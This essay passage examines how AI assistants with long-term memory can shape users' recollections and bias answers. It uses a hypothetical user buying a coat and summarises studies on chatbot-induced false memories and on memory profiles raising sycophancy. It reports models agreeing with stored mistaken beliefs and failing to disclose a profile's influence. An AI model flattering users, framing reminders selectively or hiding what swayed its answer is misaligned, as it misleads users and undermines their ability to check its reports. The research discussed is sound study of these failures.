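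Their messages also became 4.3% shorter each day, which would add up to about 44% over the two weeks. Ratings of helpfulness rose over the same period, so the shorter messages may not have been a sign of self-censorship. Some participants said they had learned to write efficiently or to wait for the companion's questions. Another shared less because the companion's advice had become repetitive. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much memory contributed to these changes.

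Interviews suggest that the same person can feel both cared for and exposed. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some users of AI companions said that feeling seen or heard had led them to share more than they intended. But one of them was careful with ChatGPT, describing it as a "very intelligent box" to put information into. Others removed conversations from a companion's memory to shape what it "knew" about them. So a user may share more with a product that feels like a partner than with one that feels like a database, even if both keep much the same record.

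### Knowing when to bring something up

Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI companions and other chatbots about times when their AI had remembered or forgotten something. The users wanted to be remembered. One liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine she had made had dried yet. But they objected when the AI brought up accurate memories at the wrong time. A companion asked one user if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another kept returning to details of a painful experience after its user had tried to move on.

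In one role-play, a companion put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene without saying that he remembered it. The user preferred this to an announcement, but the gesture worked because the user also remembered the scene. Ruth could not recognise a silent reference to March.

The researchers turned the interviews into instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, a model should check that it is still valid, that the user permits this use, that it would improve the reply, that now is the right time and that the reply doesn't rely on it for more than it should. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask first. In tests on 80 invented scenarios, two AI judges preferred replies written with these instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No users judged the replies, and the advantage was much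 smaller against a prompt with the same general advice on conversation but no instructions about memory.

One interviewee wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, but Guo and colleagues point out that the question can itself be an unwelcome reminder. They recommend wording it without revealing the memory's content, which works only if the user can guess what the assistant has in mind. If it asked Ruth, "May I take into account something you told me in the spring?", she wouldn't know what she was agreeing to. For her permission to mean much, the assistant would have to tell her what it remembers, even if she found that uncomfortable.

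### Therapists, doctors and confessors

One-sided knowledge alone does not make a relationship objectionable. People already accept some relationships in which the other person knows far more about them than they learn in return. A therapist, for example, may know a client's fears in detail while revealing little about her own life. This usually benefits the client, who would get less help with his own problems if he had to listen to hers.

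Professionals can also use what their clients have forgotten. A therapist might choose a question because of something the client said a year ago and not mention the connection. Ruth's assistant does much the same when it silently draws on her March remark. The practice is easier to accept from a therapist because several conditions limit what a therapist may do with her knowledge.

One condition is the therapist's role. She does not normally sell her clients coats or advise them on credit cards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to avoid taking on a second role with a client, such as business partner, if it could reasonably be expected to lead to exploitation. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable limit, because part of its value is that it can help with any subject. Starting a new chat may not create such a limit. One user whom Guo and colleagues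 interviewed started a new chat to keep a personal problem out of an unrelated task, and objected when the AI brought the problem up anyway.

Confidentiality is another condition, and assistants meet it in part. Providers do not ordinarily show one user's chats to another. But a patient's confidence in her doctor also depends on knowing who else may see or use what she says, and companies may use conversations for purposes such as training new models. Some users expect little secrecy from the company. One user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* was sure the provider kept its own copy of their conversations.

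The most important condition for Ruth is a duty to the client, because the assistant could harm her without telling anyone her secret. Catholic canon law forbids priests to reveal what they hear in confession, and also forbids them to use it to the penitent's detriment, even when there is no risk of revealing it. Under that rule, a confessor who also sold coats could not use a penitent's anxiety to get a better price, even if nobody else found out.

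An assistant may well behave as if it had such a duty, and its provider may train it to act in users' interests. But a professional owes the duty personally and can lose a licence or position for breaching it, while the assistant's behaviour depends on choices by a company with commercial interests. Some doctors and therapists exploit their patients despite these safeguards. But the safeguards still give a patient a reason to trust someone who remembers more than she does, without keeping track of everything she has said.

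## Who gets to say what happened

When a therapist and her client disagree about what the client said a year ago, the therapist has her notes, but the client usually remembers enough of the session to object. Ruth has forgotten what she said in March, so she can't check her assistant's account against her own memory. Dorri and Zwick call the resulting authority "narrative control," and they think it can arise without any dispute. A routine summary that starts "Over the past year, we..." or "You usually respond..." already frames the relationship in the provider's terms.

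The assistant can shape Ruth's account of her past. It picks one episode out of hundreds, puts it into words that may not be hers, and leaves out what surrounded it. It can't avoid doing these things, because a reminder that included everything would be a transcript. Ruth then accepts the result, and may later take it for her own recollection.

### Three reminders of one remark

Suppose that in the March chat, besides mentioning her overspending, Ruth wrote that the habit had started during a bad month at work and that she was saving for a good winter coat. When she asks about the $900 coat in November, the assistant could remind her in any of these ways.

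| Reminder | Wording | Likely effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "On 12 March you wrote, 'I overspend late at night when I'm anxious.' You also said you were saving for a winter coat. Here is that chat." | She can weigh both remarks and check them. |
| Selective | "You told me in March that you overspend late at night when you're anxious, and it's 11:30 now." | Buying the coat looks like a relapse. |
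| False | "In March you told me you had a shopping addiction and asked me to talk you out of big purchases." | Buying the coat looks like breaking a promise. |

The selective reminder is entirely true. "You've been saving for this coat since March" is also true, but it would encourage her to buy the coat, which would benefit a company that earned a commission on the sale. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore not show whether a reminder was fair.

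The false reminder could come from a bad summary, without anyone intending to deceive her. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after chats about mundane tasks, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. When the user had made a passing anxious remark, between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned it, depending on the model. Without the remark, at most 5% of notes mentioned anything similar. The paper concludes that all the models turn passing remarks into stored traits, but its count includes any note that mentions anxiety, numbers or forms, so some notes may have recorded the remark as a single comment rather than as a trait. But once a note describes a trait, a reminder based on it will probably do so too.

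Small changes in wording can also alter what people remember. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates varied markedly with the verb used in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

### Whoever tells the story

Psychologists have studied what happens when one member of a group does most of the remembering. In *On the Formation of Collective Memories*, Cuc, Ozuru and colleagues (2006) had people recall material alone, then in a group, then alone again. They examined whether a dominant narrator could add things to the group's account that the others had not recalled, and whether this changed what people remembered afterwards. They argue that talking about the past does not inevitably produce a shared memory, and that whether it does depends partly on whether the group has a narrator.

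A later experiment, reported in *The role of narratorship and expertise in social remembering* (2009), separated the effect of telling the story from the effect of being seen as an expert on it. Groups of three or four people discussed what they remembered. Both contributed to false recollections, but narrating contributed more. If this carries over to assistants, Ruth could doubt that software understands her and still adopt its version of March, because nobody else is telling the story or interrupting, as another member of a human group might.

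The doctor Grant Blashki describes something similar in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). At the end of 2025, ChatGPT gave him a summary of his year, drawn from 909 conversations, with three themes it had identified without being asked. He found it accurate and accepted it "without question", which bothered him afterwards. He had done none of the thinking that usually leads to self-knowledge. One person's reaction can't show how common this is, but it shows that a user can accept an assistant's account without any argument over the facts.

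### What the reminder leaves out

An omission can affect Ruth's memory as well as her decision about the coat. Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, asked pairs of people to study the same material. One person then recalled part of it while the other listened. In a final test, the listeners tended to forget unmentioned details that were related to what the speaker had recalled. This happened with word pairs, stories and free-flowing conversation. The usual explanation is that listeners silently remember along with the speaker, and that recalling one memory suppresses competing ones.

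The effect extends to people's memories of their own lives. In *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012) asked 48 strangers to each describe personal memories in response to cues such as "happy" or "horrified". The strangers were later paired, and each pair studied one member's memories. One person in the pair then repeatedly recalled some of these aloud while the other listened.

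In the final test, the 47 people whose results the researchers analysed recalled 71% of the rehearsed memories. They recalled 56% of memories whose cues the speaker had not rehearsed, but only 30% of unrehearsed memories that shared a cue with rehearsed ones. Speakers and listeners showed a similar pattern, and the loss was no smaller when the memories were their own. The researchers found the effect again in couples and in free conversation.

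So if the assistant kept mentioning Ruth's late-night spending, she might find it harder to recall that she had been saving for a coat. In *Building a collective memory* (Hirst and Coman, 2018), "forgetting" means that a memory comes to mind less easily, not that it has gone. The review reports that the effect can last a week or even a month after enough repetition, especially when the repetitions are spread out. An assistant that consults the same profile in every chat could easily repeat itself in this way.

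But Ruth's eight-month delay may reverse the effect, at least at first. In *Selective memory retrieval in social groups* (2015), Abel and Bäuml tested this with 128 students who learned lists of words and recalled them in pairs. A few minutes after learning, listeners recalled 24.4% of the remaining words if their partner had already recalled the others, and 39.4% if nobody had gone first. After 24 hours, the partner's recall helped, raising the figure from 21.9% to 36.3%. Abel and Bäuml suggest that hearing part of a faded experience brings back its context, which then helps people remember the rest.

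In Stone and colleagues' study, selective recall made participants forget even though their memories were years old. Abel and Bäuml's explanation is that the participants had just gone over their memories, so the context was already fresh. This suggests that the first mention of March might help Ruth remember the coat fund, but a run of one-sided reminders soon afterwards might make her forget it again. No one has tested that sequence with an assistant.

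Two other findings make it harder to predict how much an assistant's omissions will affect what a user forgets. Listeners in the 2007 research forgot the omitted details when they were checking the speaker's accuracy, but not when they were paying attention only to how fluently the speaker talked. A user who carefully compares a reminder with her own memory might therefore forget more of what it leaves out than one who skims it. Princeton students who heard a podcast also forgot what it left out when the speaker was from Princeton, but not when the speaker was from Yale. It is not known whether people treat an assistant as a member of their own group.

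### Taking on someone else's errors

In experiments on memory conformity, two witnesses see slightly different versions of an event and then discuss it, so each unknowingly gives the other false details. Their separate accounts then tend to become more alike. This is one form of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event makes people's reports of it less accurate. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combined 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies.

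Machines can also introduce errors into people's memories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which a social robot gave people incorrect words before a memory test. The participants incorporated 77% of these words into their memories, and the robot influenced them about as much as a human did.

Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in a written survey or from a chatbot they believed was a police interviewer. One question asked about a camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The scripted chatbot only asked the questions. The generative chatbot, which used a language model, also followed instructions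 to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people went on to accept.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---:|---:|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

A week later, the generative chatbot's influence persisted, and the people who had used it were still more confident in their false memories than the group that had skipped the questions. But that group's errors had nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups' error rates shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The experiment is also better evidence about chatbots that praise wrong answers than about chatbots in general. A sycophantic commercial assistant may sometimes praise wrong answers without being instructed to.

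Conversation seems to mislead people more than reading does. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article, then read a summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot or do neither. Some summaries and chatbots were honest, while others mixed false points with true ones. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that they also remembered the fewest true points, and that the misleading summary's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Ruth might therefore be more likely to adopt an error that came up in conversation than one she read on a memory summary page.

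MIT Media Lab, where these researchers work, describes a related experiment in which 200 people viewed photographs and later saw either the originals or altered versions. AI-generated videos made from edited photographs roughly doubled the number of false recollections.

These experiments tested people's memories of films, articles and pictures they had just seen, and none involved an assistant with long-term memory. Ruth's assistant would be describing something she said herself eight months earlier. People may be harder to mislead about their own lives, but research on invented childhood events suggests that many can still be misled. Chan and colleagues cite a reanalysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, in which 30.4% formed a false memory of the event. The figure was 46.1% when participants were given personally relevant details, asked to imagine the event and not shown a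 photograph of it. An assistant with a profile of Ruth would have many such details and could include them by accident.

She might also not notice that a phrase was never hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them up, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. They later identified the source correctly 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI, but only 37.7% of the time for one of the combinations in which they had used the chatbot for part of the work. If the assistant had suggested the words "shopping addiction" in March, Ruth could later believe that she had chosen them.

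The false reminder can work even if Ruth forms no false memory. She only has to think, "I must have said that." The laboratory studies measure what people remember, so they could miss someone who remembers nothing but believes the assistant.

### Being held to an earlier self

An assistant's account of someone can also be accurate about the past but out of date. If its profile of Ruth still describes her as an overspender after she has stopped shopping at night, it might suggest cheaper coats or add a warning to every answer about money. Those answers could prompt her to talk about her spending again, adding new material that seems to confirm the profile.

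When Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users about memory, some described companions that kept using outdated facts about them or turned a single experience into a lasting label such as "introverted". Friends label one another too, but a friend who sees Ruth regularly has other evidence of how she lives. The assistant mostly has what she types, and people seldom mention that they have stopped doing something.

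Another of Dorri and Zwick's untested propositions is that the harm will be greater when organisations share such records or reuse them for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. A habit that Ruth has given up could then affect how a lender treats her, as well as how her assistant talks to her.

Quoting an old statement may also put pressure on her. Most people dislike appearing inconsistent, and "In March you said you wanted to stop doing this" makes buying the coat feel like going back on her word. Forgetting would ordinarily spare her this, because people who misremember their old opinions as closer to their present ones can change their minds without feeling inconsistent.

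Sometimes that pressure is what the user wants. If Ruth had asked the assistant in March to hold her to a spending limit, quoting her request would help her do what she had decided when she was calm. But she only described a habit, and a reminder that presented it as a resolution would credit her with a commitment she never made. An assistant could also steer her with her own words by quoting only the statements that favour one choice. Even a real resolution can go out of date, because she may have had good reasons to drop it.

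Dorri and Zwick's example of a financial adviser that brings up last year's regrets illustrates the pressure but doesn't measure it. An experiment could, by asking people for their views, waiting until most had forgotten their answers, and then quoting the answers back to a random half before a related decision. If the quotation created pressure, that half would choose more in line with their old views than the other half. A third group could receive an invented quotation, which would show whether people also try to be consistent with things they never said.

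### When the record is right

An accurate record can correct a flattering memory. If Ruth now remembers having her spending under control in the spring, her own messages could show that she didn't. She might not enjoy reading them, but without them she would base next year's budget on a false memory of her spending.

The assistant's record can also protect someone whose memory another person denies. Suppose Ruth's brother insists that she agreed in June to lend him $2,000, and says she has forgotten because she forgets everything. On the evening he asked, she had pasted his message into a chat and asked for help wording a refusal. The dated chat doesn't prove what she eventually told him, but it is good evidence of what she intended at the time, so she no longer has only his word and her own doubtful memory to go on. Dorri and Zwick warn that, at the extreme, a company could do to its users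 what the brother is doing to Ruth, by presenting edited accounts of the past backed by seemingly authoritative logs.

The record protects Ruth less when her dispute is with the company that keeps it. In another of Dorri and Zwick's examples, a user contests a refused loan or a change to a subscription, and the provider cites archived conversations that the user cannot match with records of their own. Ruth would have a similar problem in a dispute over the assistant's advice if the record left out the assistant's replies.

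Whether a record corrects Ruth's memory or replaces it depends above all on whether she can open the original exchange. Research on warnings helps explain why. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies in which researchers warned people, just before a memory test, that they had received or might have received false information. On average, the warnings cut the misinformation effect by more than half. In one experiment, a warning that named the false detail almost eliminated the effect.

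Those witnesses had seen the event, so a warning could prompt them to check their own memories. Ruth has forgotten the March conversation, so she has no memory to check. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes might make her doubt the reminder, but it wouldn't show her what she had really said. She could find that in the original chat, which serves the same purpose as a witness's own memory in the experiments.

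If Ruth opened the chat, she would see immediately that the false reminder was wrong. She would see what the selective one left out only if she read far enough to find the coat fund, so a link to the whole conversation is better than a link to one sentence. Neither link would lead her to a different chat from August in which she said she had stopped shopping at night. To find that, she would have to search her full history, and she would need a reason to suspect that the assistant had left something out.

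Under ChatGPT's original design, a saved entry could remain after the user deleted the chat it came from. If Ruth had deleted the March chat to protect her privacy, she would also have deleted the only thing that could show the entry was wrong.

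## How a stored profile changes the assistant's answers

A stored entry can unintentionally bias an assistant's answer. The model is trained to give answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so it treats an entry in its prompt as evidence of what this user wants. If the entry describes a mistaken belief, and the software dropped the assistant's correction when it condensed the chat, the model receives the belief without the correction.

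In an example from *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued that going to a work seminar with a cold shows dedication, and the assistant objected that this could spread the illness. Mem0, a service that adds memory to AI models, condensed the chat into one entry that recorded the user's belief but left out the objection. The researchers then asked a model what a man with a cold should do about an important seminar. The model chose the answer that the test counts as right when it had no memory, but chose the other answer when the Mem0 entry was in its prompt. When the researchers replaced the entry with a summary that included the objection, the model chose the right answer again.

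This is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Two weeks of real conversations

The best evidence from real users comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study at MIT and Penn State. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini instead of their usual chatbots. Each student had one continuous conversation with it and made 90 queries on average.

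The researchers then tested whether five models gave more agreeable advice when they had this history. They took ten dilemmas in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and had ChatGPT rewrite them as short questions ending in a version of "Was I wrong?" In one, a traveller had gone to a hotel during a 17-hour airport delay and left behind a friend who had no visa. An answer counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

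Each model answered under four conditions: no context, a student's conversations, a profile of up to 20 sentences condensed from those conversations, and synthetic chats of the same length that were unrelated to the student. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Student's conversations | Condensed profile |
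|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | – | – |

(A dash means that the researchers reported no significant change.)

Four of the five models became more agreeable when given some kind of information from the student. For three of them, the condensed profile had by far the largest effect. It took Gemini from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly.

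The synthetic chats contained factual questions and writing tasks, but no personal details that a model could use to flatter the user. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

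Length can't explain the effect of the profile, which was much shorter than the conversations. But the profile came with an instruction to use the student's personality traits when answering, and the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. In line with this, models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more agreeable. But the researchers did not test the instruction with an empty profile, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the information. Google DeepMind's trial of chatbot memory had the same problem.

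The researchers used a different test for "perspective sycophancy", the extent to which an answer adopts the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with access to a student's conversations and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference. But the models also guessed each student's politics, and their explanations matched the student's politics more closely when the guess was accurate. Ratings were about a quarter of a point higher for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 points higher for Claude when the model had a very accurate picture of the student than when it could infer nothing.

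The two kinds of sycophancy seem to have different causes. A model can tell Ruth that she did nothing wrong without knowing anything about her, but it can't slant an explanation towards her politics unless it knows what they are. The researchers did not test whether a condensed profile would increase this slant.

### When the correction is lost

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer studied what happens when software condenses a conversation. They simulated chats in which a user states a mistaken belief and an assistant corrects it, then asked five models a related question. The models received either the full chat or what one of three commercial memory services (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. For questions that a model had answered correctly without any context, the researchers measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that fit the user's belief. These are the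 results for 200 moral questions.

| Model | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The paper's most extreme result, a 25-fold increase, comes from comparing the first two numbers in the top row. The ratio is so high partly because Claude almost never switched when it had the full chat. Kimi's rate rose only about fourfold, but Kimi switched far more often.

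The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine. Claude's rate rose from 3.0% with the full chat to 6.8% with Mem0, and the highest rate for any model was 14.4%. The researchers found no meaningful sycophancy on mathematics. They suggest that models are most sycophantic when a question is ambiguous and their confidence in the answer is lower.

The right answers to the moral questions are also the most open to dispute. In one question, a bully demands a boy's lunch money, and the test counts standing up to the bully as right and running away as wrong, though many parents would advise running. If a user has said that she puts safety first, a model that changes its answer to running away may be following her values.

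Further tests suggest that lost corrections explain part of the effect. When the simulated assistant pushed back instead of agreeing with the user, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant says, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user said they accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. So if a person agrees with a correction but closes the chat without saying so, the system may store only the mistake.

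Lost corrections can't be the whole explanation, though. Even when the assistant had agreed with the user, leaving no correction to lose, the sycophancy rate was 15.5% with the full chat and 43.7% with Mem0. How the entries are labeled also seems to matter. Models were sycophantic 31.2% of the time when Bensal and colleagues presented the extracted entries as "available memories", but 20.0% when they presented the same entries as earlier conversation.

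*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other memory systems. One made a small model, Qwen3-8B, more accurate on average than the full dialogue did. But the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 24.7% to 35.0% on one set of tasks, and its use of outdated memories rose from 56.2% to 64.9% on another. The paper suggests that memory systems make a user's history stand out more than it does in a long transcript.

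The same influence helps when the user is right. In Bensal and colleagues' simulations, a record of the user's correct belief led models to fix 72–87% of their initially wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of those to scientific questions. The full chat worked nearly as well, so condensing it into a record seems to increase the harm from wrong beliefs more than the benefit from correct ones.

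### A profile against an open objection

Information in a profile can change a model's answers more than the user's arguments can. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), also from Writer, tested eight models on questions about companies' accounts. In some tests, the user disputed the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In others, the prompt included invented information about the user that pointed towards a wrong answer.

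On a set of questions called FinanceBench, GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, whether or not the user proposed a wrong answer. With the misleading profile, its accuracy fell to 49%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 71% when the user objected and to 24% with the profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, because an open objection lowered its accuracy at least as much as the profile did. With neutral profiles, such as one about a user who likes brief answers and dark mode, every model scored between 80% and 85%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drops.

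The models often didn't disclose the profile's influence. In a harder test, they had to find the documents themselves and received the profile from a memory tool. When GPT-5.2 and two Claude models got a question wrong, they didn't acknowledge the profile's influence at least 95% of the time, although they would have made some of those errors anyway. This is a particular problem for someone like Ruth, who can discount a sudden reversal when her own objection is on the screen but sees nothing unusual when an entry from March changes the answer.

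These profiles were harsher than most real ones because a model had written them with instructions to sway the answer. One was closer to a threat than a preference: it described an analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating a company's growth rate at above 18%, and who could reject AI tools for the whole team. In another, the user's team used a simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. An assistant that used the team's formula might be doing its job, but the test would mark its answer as an error if it differed from the expected one.

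### Memories in the wrong setting

An accurate but irrelevant memory can also spoil an answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this problem and for reinforcing users' beliefs, with 200 questions on each. Another 100 questions tested whether models used memories that would help. A summary of the paper for general readers gives the example of remembering that a user is vegetarian when suggesting recipes. Each question came with a profile of 4 to 16 invented entries.

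An assistant can misapply memories in subtle ways, such as by attributing the user's traits to someone else. If Ruth asked how to help a friend who spends too much, the assistant might assume that the friend shops because she is anxious, as Ruth is. Memories about one subject can also wrongly affect answers about another. This was most frequent when memories about a user's education and early experiences affected answers about health, which happened in 61% of such cases.

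The median model failed on 53% of the questions about misapplied memories and 97.8% of those about reinforced beliefs. These rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers searched for profiles and questions that made other models fail, and counted a model as failing a question if any one of three responses was bad. With a single response per question, the medians are about 28% and 87%, based on the researchers' figures. The model that judged the responses agreed with a human rater about what counted as a failure only 78–79% of the time.

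Some of the agreement also had nothing to do with memory. Five models still failed about 30% of the questions about beliefs when they had no profile, although the judge could still see the profile and may have read agreement into their answers. When the researchers replaced the profile with entries from other invented users, failure rates on a sample of these questions fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. So irrelevant text may make some models slightly more agreeable, as in the MIT and Penn State study, but a relevant belief has a much larger effect.

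A model that uses helpful memories well may still be bad at resisting harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 missed a helpful memory only 2% of the time but failed 87.5% of the questions about beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of both kinds of harm, misapplying memories 4% of the time and reinforcing beliefs 59% of the time, but it missed helpful memories 23% of the time. Across all 18 models, these abilities were only weakly related.

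### How close the tests come to real products

None of these experiments tested the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each study used a substitute for some part of it. Jain and colleagues explain that companies don't offer those memory features through the interface that researchers use to run models in bulk.

| Study | Conversations | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Real, from 38 students | Profiles made with a research prompt |
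| Bensal and colleagues | Simulated | Three commercial services, with default settings |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Invented information about the user |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | None | Invented profiles, in a prompt modelled on those of real products |

Bensal and colleagues tested services that businesses can buy, so their study came closest to a deployed product. But each simulated user had only one conversation, and it was about the same subject as the later question. A real profile also contains unrelated details, such as recipes and travel plans, which might dilute the effect of any one belief, but it might repeat the same belief several times. The models in all four studies date from early 2026 or before, and companies have since released newer ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

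### Telling adaptation from sycophancy

An assistant that ignored everything about Ruth would give her worse advice, so a change in its answer is not necessarily a fault. Suppose in March she also wrote that expensive clothes always pay for themselves, and the assistant replied that this is true only of things she wears for years. The software saved two entries, "User believes expensive clothes are a good investment" and "User has $300 a month for clothes". In November she asks whether the $900 coat is good value. Similar coats sell for about $600.

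Without a profile, the assistant might answer that the coat costs $300 more than similar ones, so it isn't good value unless she especially wants that brand. If it used the entry about her budget, it could usefully add that the coat would take three months of her clothes money. If it used the entry about her belief, it might tell her that a coat like this is an investment and well worth $900. That answer leaves out the price comparison, even though similar coats still cost $300 less.

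One way to tell the two apart is to reverse an entry and ask the question again:

1. Divide the answer into claims that are true or false whoever is asking, such as how the price compares with others, and advice that properly depends on the user, such as whether she can afford it.
2. Replace the entry with its opposite, leave everything else the same, and collect several answers, because a model's responses vary.
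3. If the first kind of claim changes or disappears, the answer is sycophantic. If only the advice changes, and the entry is a reason that a good adviser would be willing to state openly, the assistant is adapting.

At $900, the coat would still be $300 above the usual price even if the profile recorded that Ruth thinks expensive clothes are a waste of money. But if the profile listed a clothing budget of $3,000 a month, the assistant should give less weight to whether she can afford the coat.

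Stating the reason matters because it lets Ruth object. If the assistant wrote, "Since you see good clothes as an investment, I'd say yes," she could reply that she no longer thinks so. Zhao and colleagues similarly consider a wrong answer that acknowledges the profile's influence nearly as good as the ideal answer, since people can at least detect the problem.

Jain told Zewe that the boundary between personalisation and sycophancy is not a fine line. That seems right for the coat, because its price is a matter of fact. It is less clear for the Amazon question, where the assistant should probably use the team's formula but point out that the standard one gives a different result. The test is weakest for questions like "Was I wrong?", because people disagree about which parts of the answer should be the same for everyone.

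### Fixes and what they cost

Researchers have tried to make models less sycophantic by changing what the software stores, what it retrieves or the instructions it gives the model. The table compares several attempts. The first three rows show sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0, and accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations. The last two show failures on questions about beliefs, and how often models failed to make full use of a helpful memory.

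| Study | Fix | Sycophancy | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Extract memories from the assistant's replies too | 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Store a summary of both sides instead of entries | 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall 73.6% → 75.7% |
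| Pulipaka and colleagues | Retrieve only entries very similar to the question | 88% → 14% | Failures 20% → 97% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Have a second model choose the relevant entries | Almost no change | Failures 19% → 27% |

Strict retrieval reduced sycophancy most, but only by making memory nearly useless. Having a second model choose the entries did less damage to memory's usefulness and cut misapplied memories from 50% to 31%. It did little to reduce sycophancy, probably because a belief about clothes is relevant to a question about a coat. Filtering by relevance can keep Ruth's anxiety out of answers to her gardening questions, but it doesn't check whether a relevant belief is true.

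Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation worked better and did not reduce recall. But when Bensal and colleagues had Mem0 process the assistant's replies, it often attributed them to the user, producing entries that described users as holding conflicting views. The researchers' summaries had no way of updating old information, so these would probably get worse as the history grew. Even with summaries, models were sycophantic about twice as often as with the full chat.

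Pulipaka and colleagues also compared instructions for using memory. Telling models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced both kinds of harm but suppressed useful personalisation. An automatically optimised prompt struck a better balance. It told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

Zhao and colleagues had another model remove biased information before the main model answered. Accuracy on FinanceBench recovered to 58–71%, well below the original 79–89%. They also tried labelling the misleading profile as unreliable, with a score of 0.05 out of 1. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 55% to 83% but did not help the smallest GPT model. The researchers could assign that score because they had planted the information themselves, but a real assistant would have to work out which of Ruth's beliefs were wrong.

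Making an answer less sycophantic also doesn't show the user what influenced it. A prompt in *MemAdapter* (2026), a more recent attempt at a fix, tells the model to treat memories as data, not instructions, and to leave sources and memory identifiers out of its reply. Ruth might get a more accurate answer about the coat from such a system, but she still couldn't tell which of her old remarks had influenced it.

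## Using remembered vulnerabilities to influence someone

A stored entry can bias an answer by accident, as when a model repeats Ruth's own opinion of expensive clothes back to her, but someone can also use it deliberately. Suppose a company earns money when she buys the coat, and its software has a note that she overspends late at night when she is anxious. The company could use the note to decide when and how to make her an offer. Many people would call this manipulation, but they also use that word for a wide range of influences, including some that Ruth would welcome.

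### What counts as manipulation

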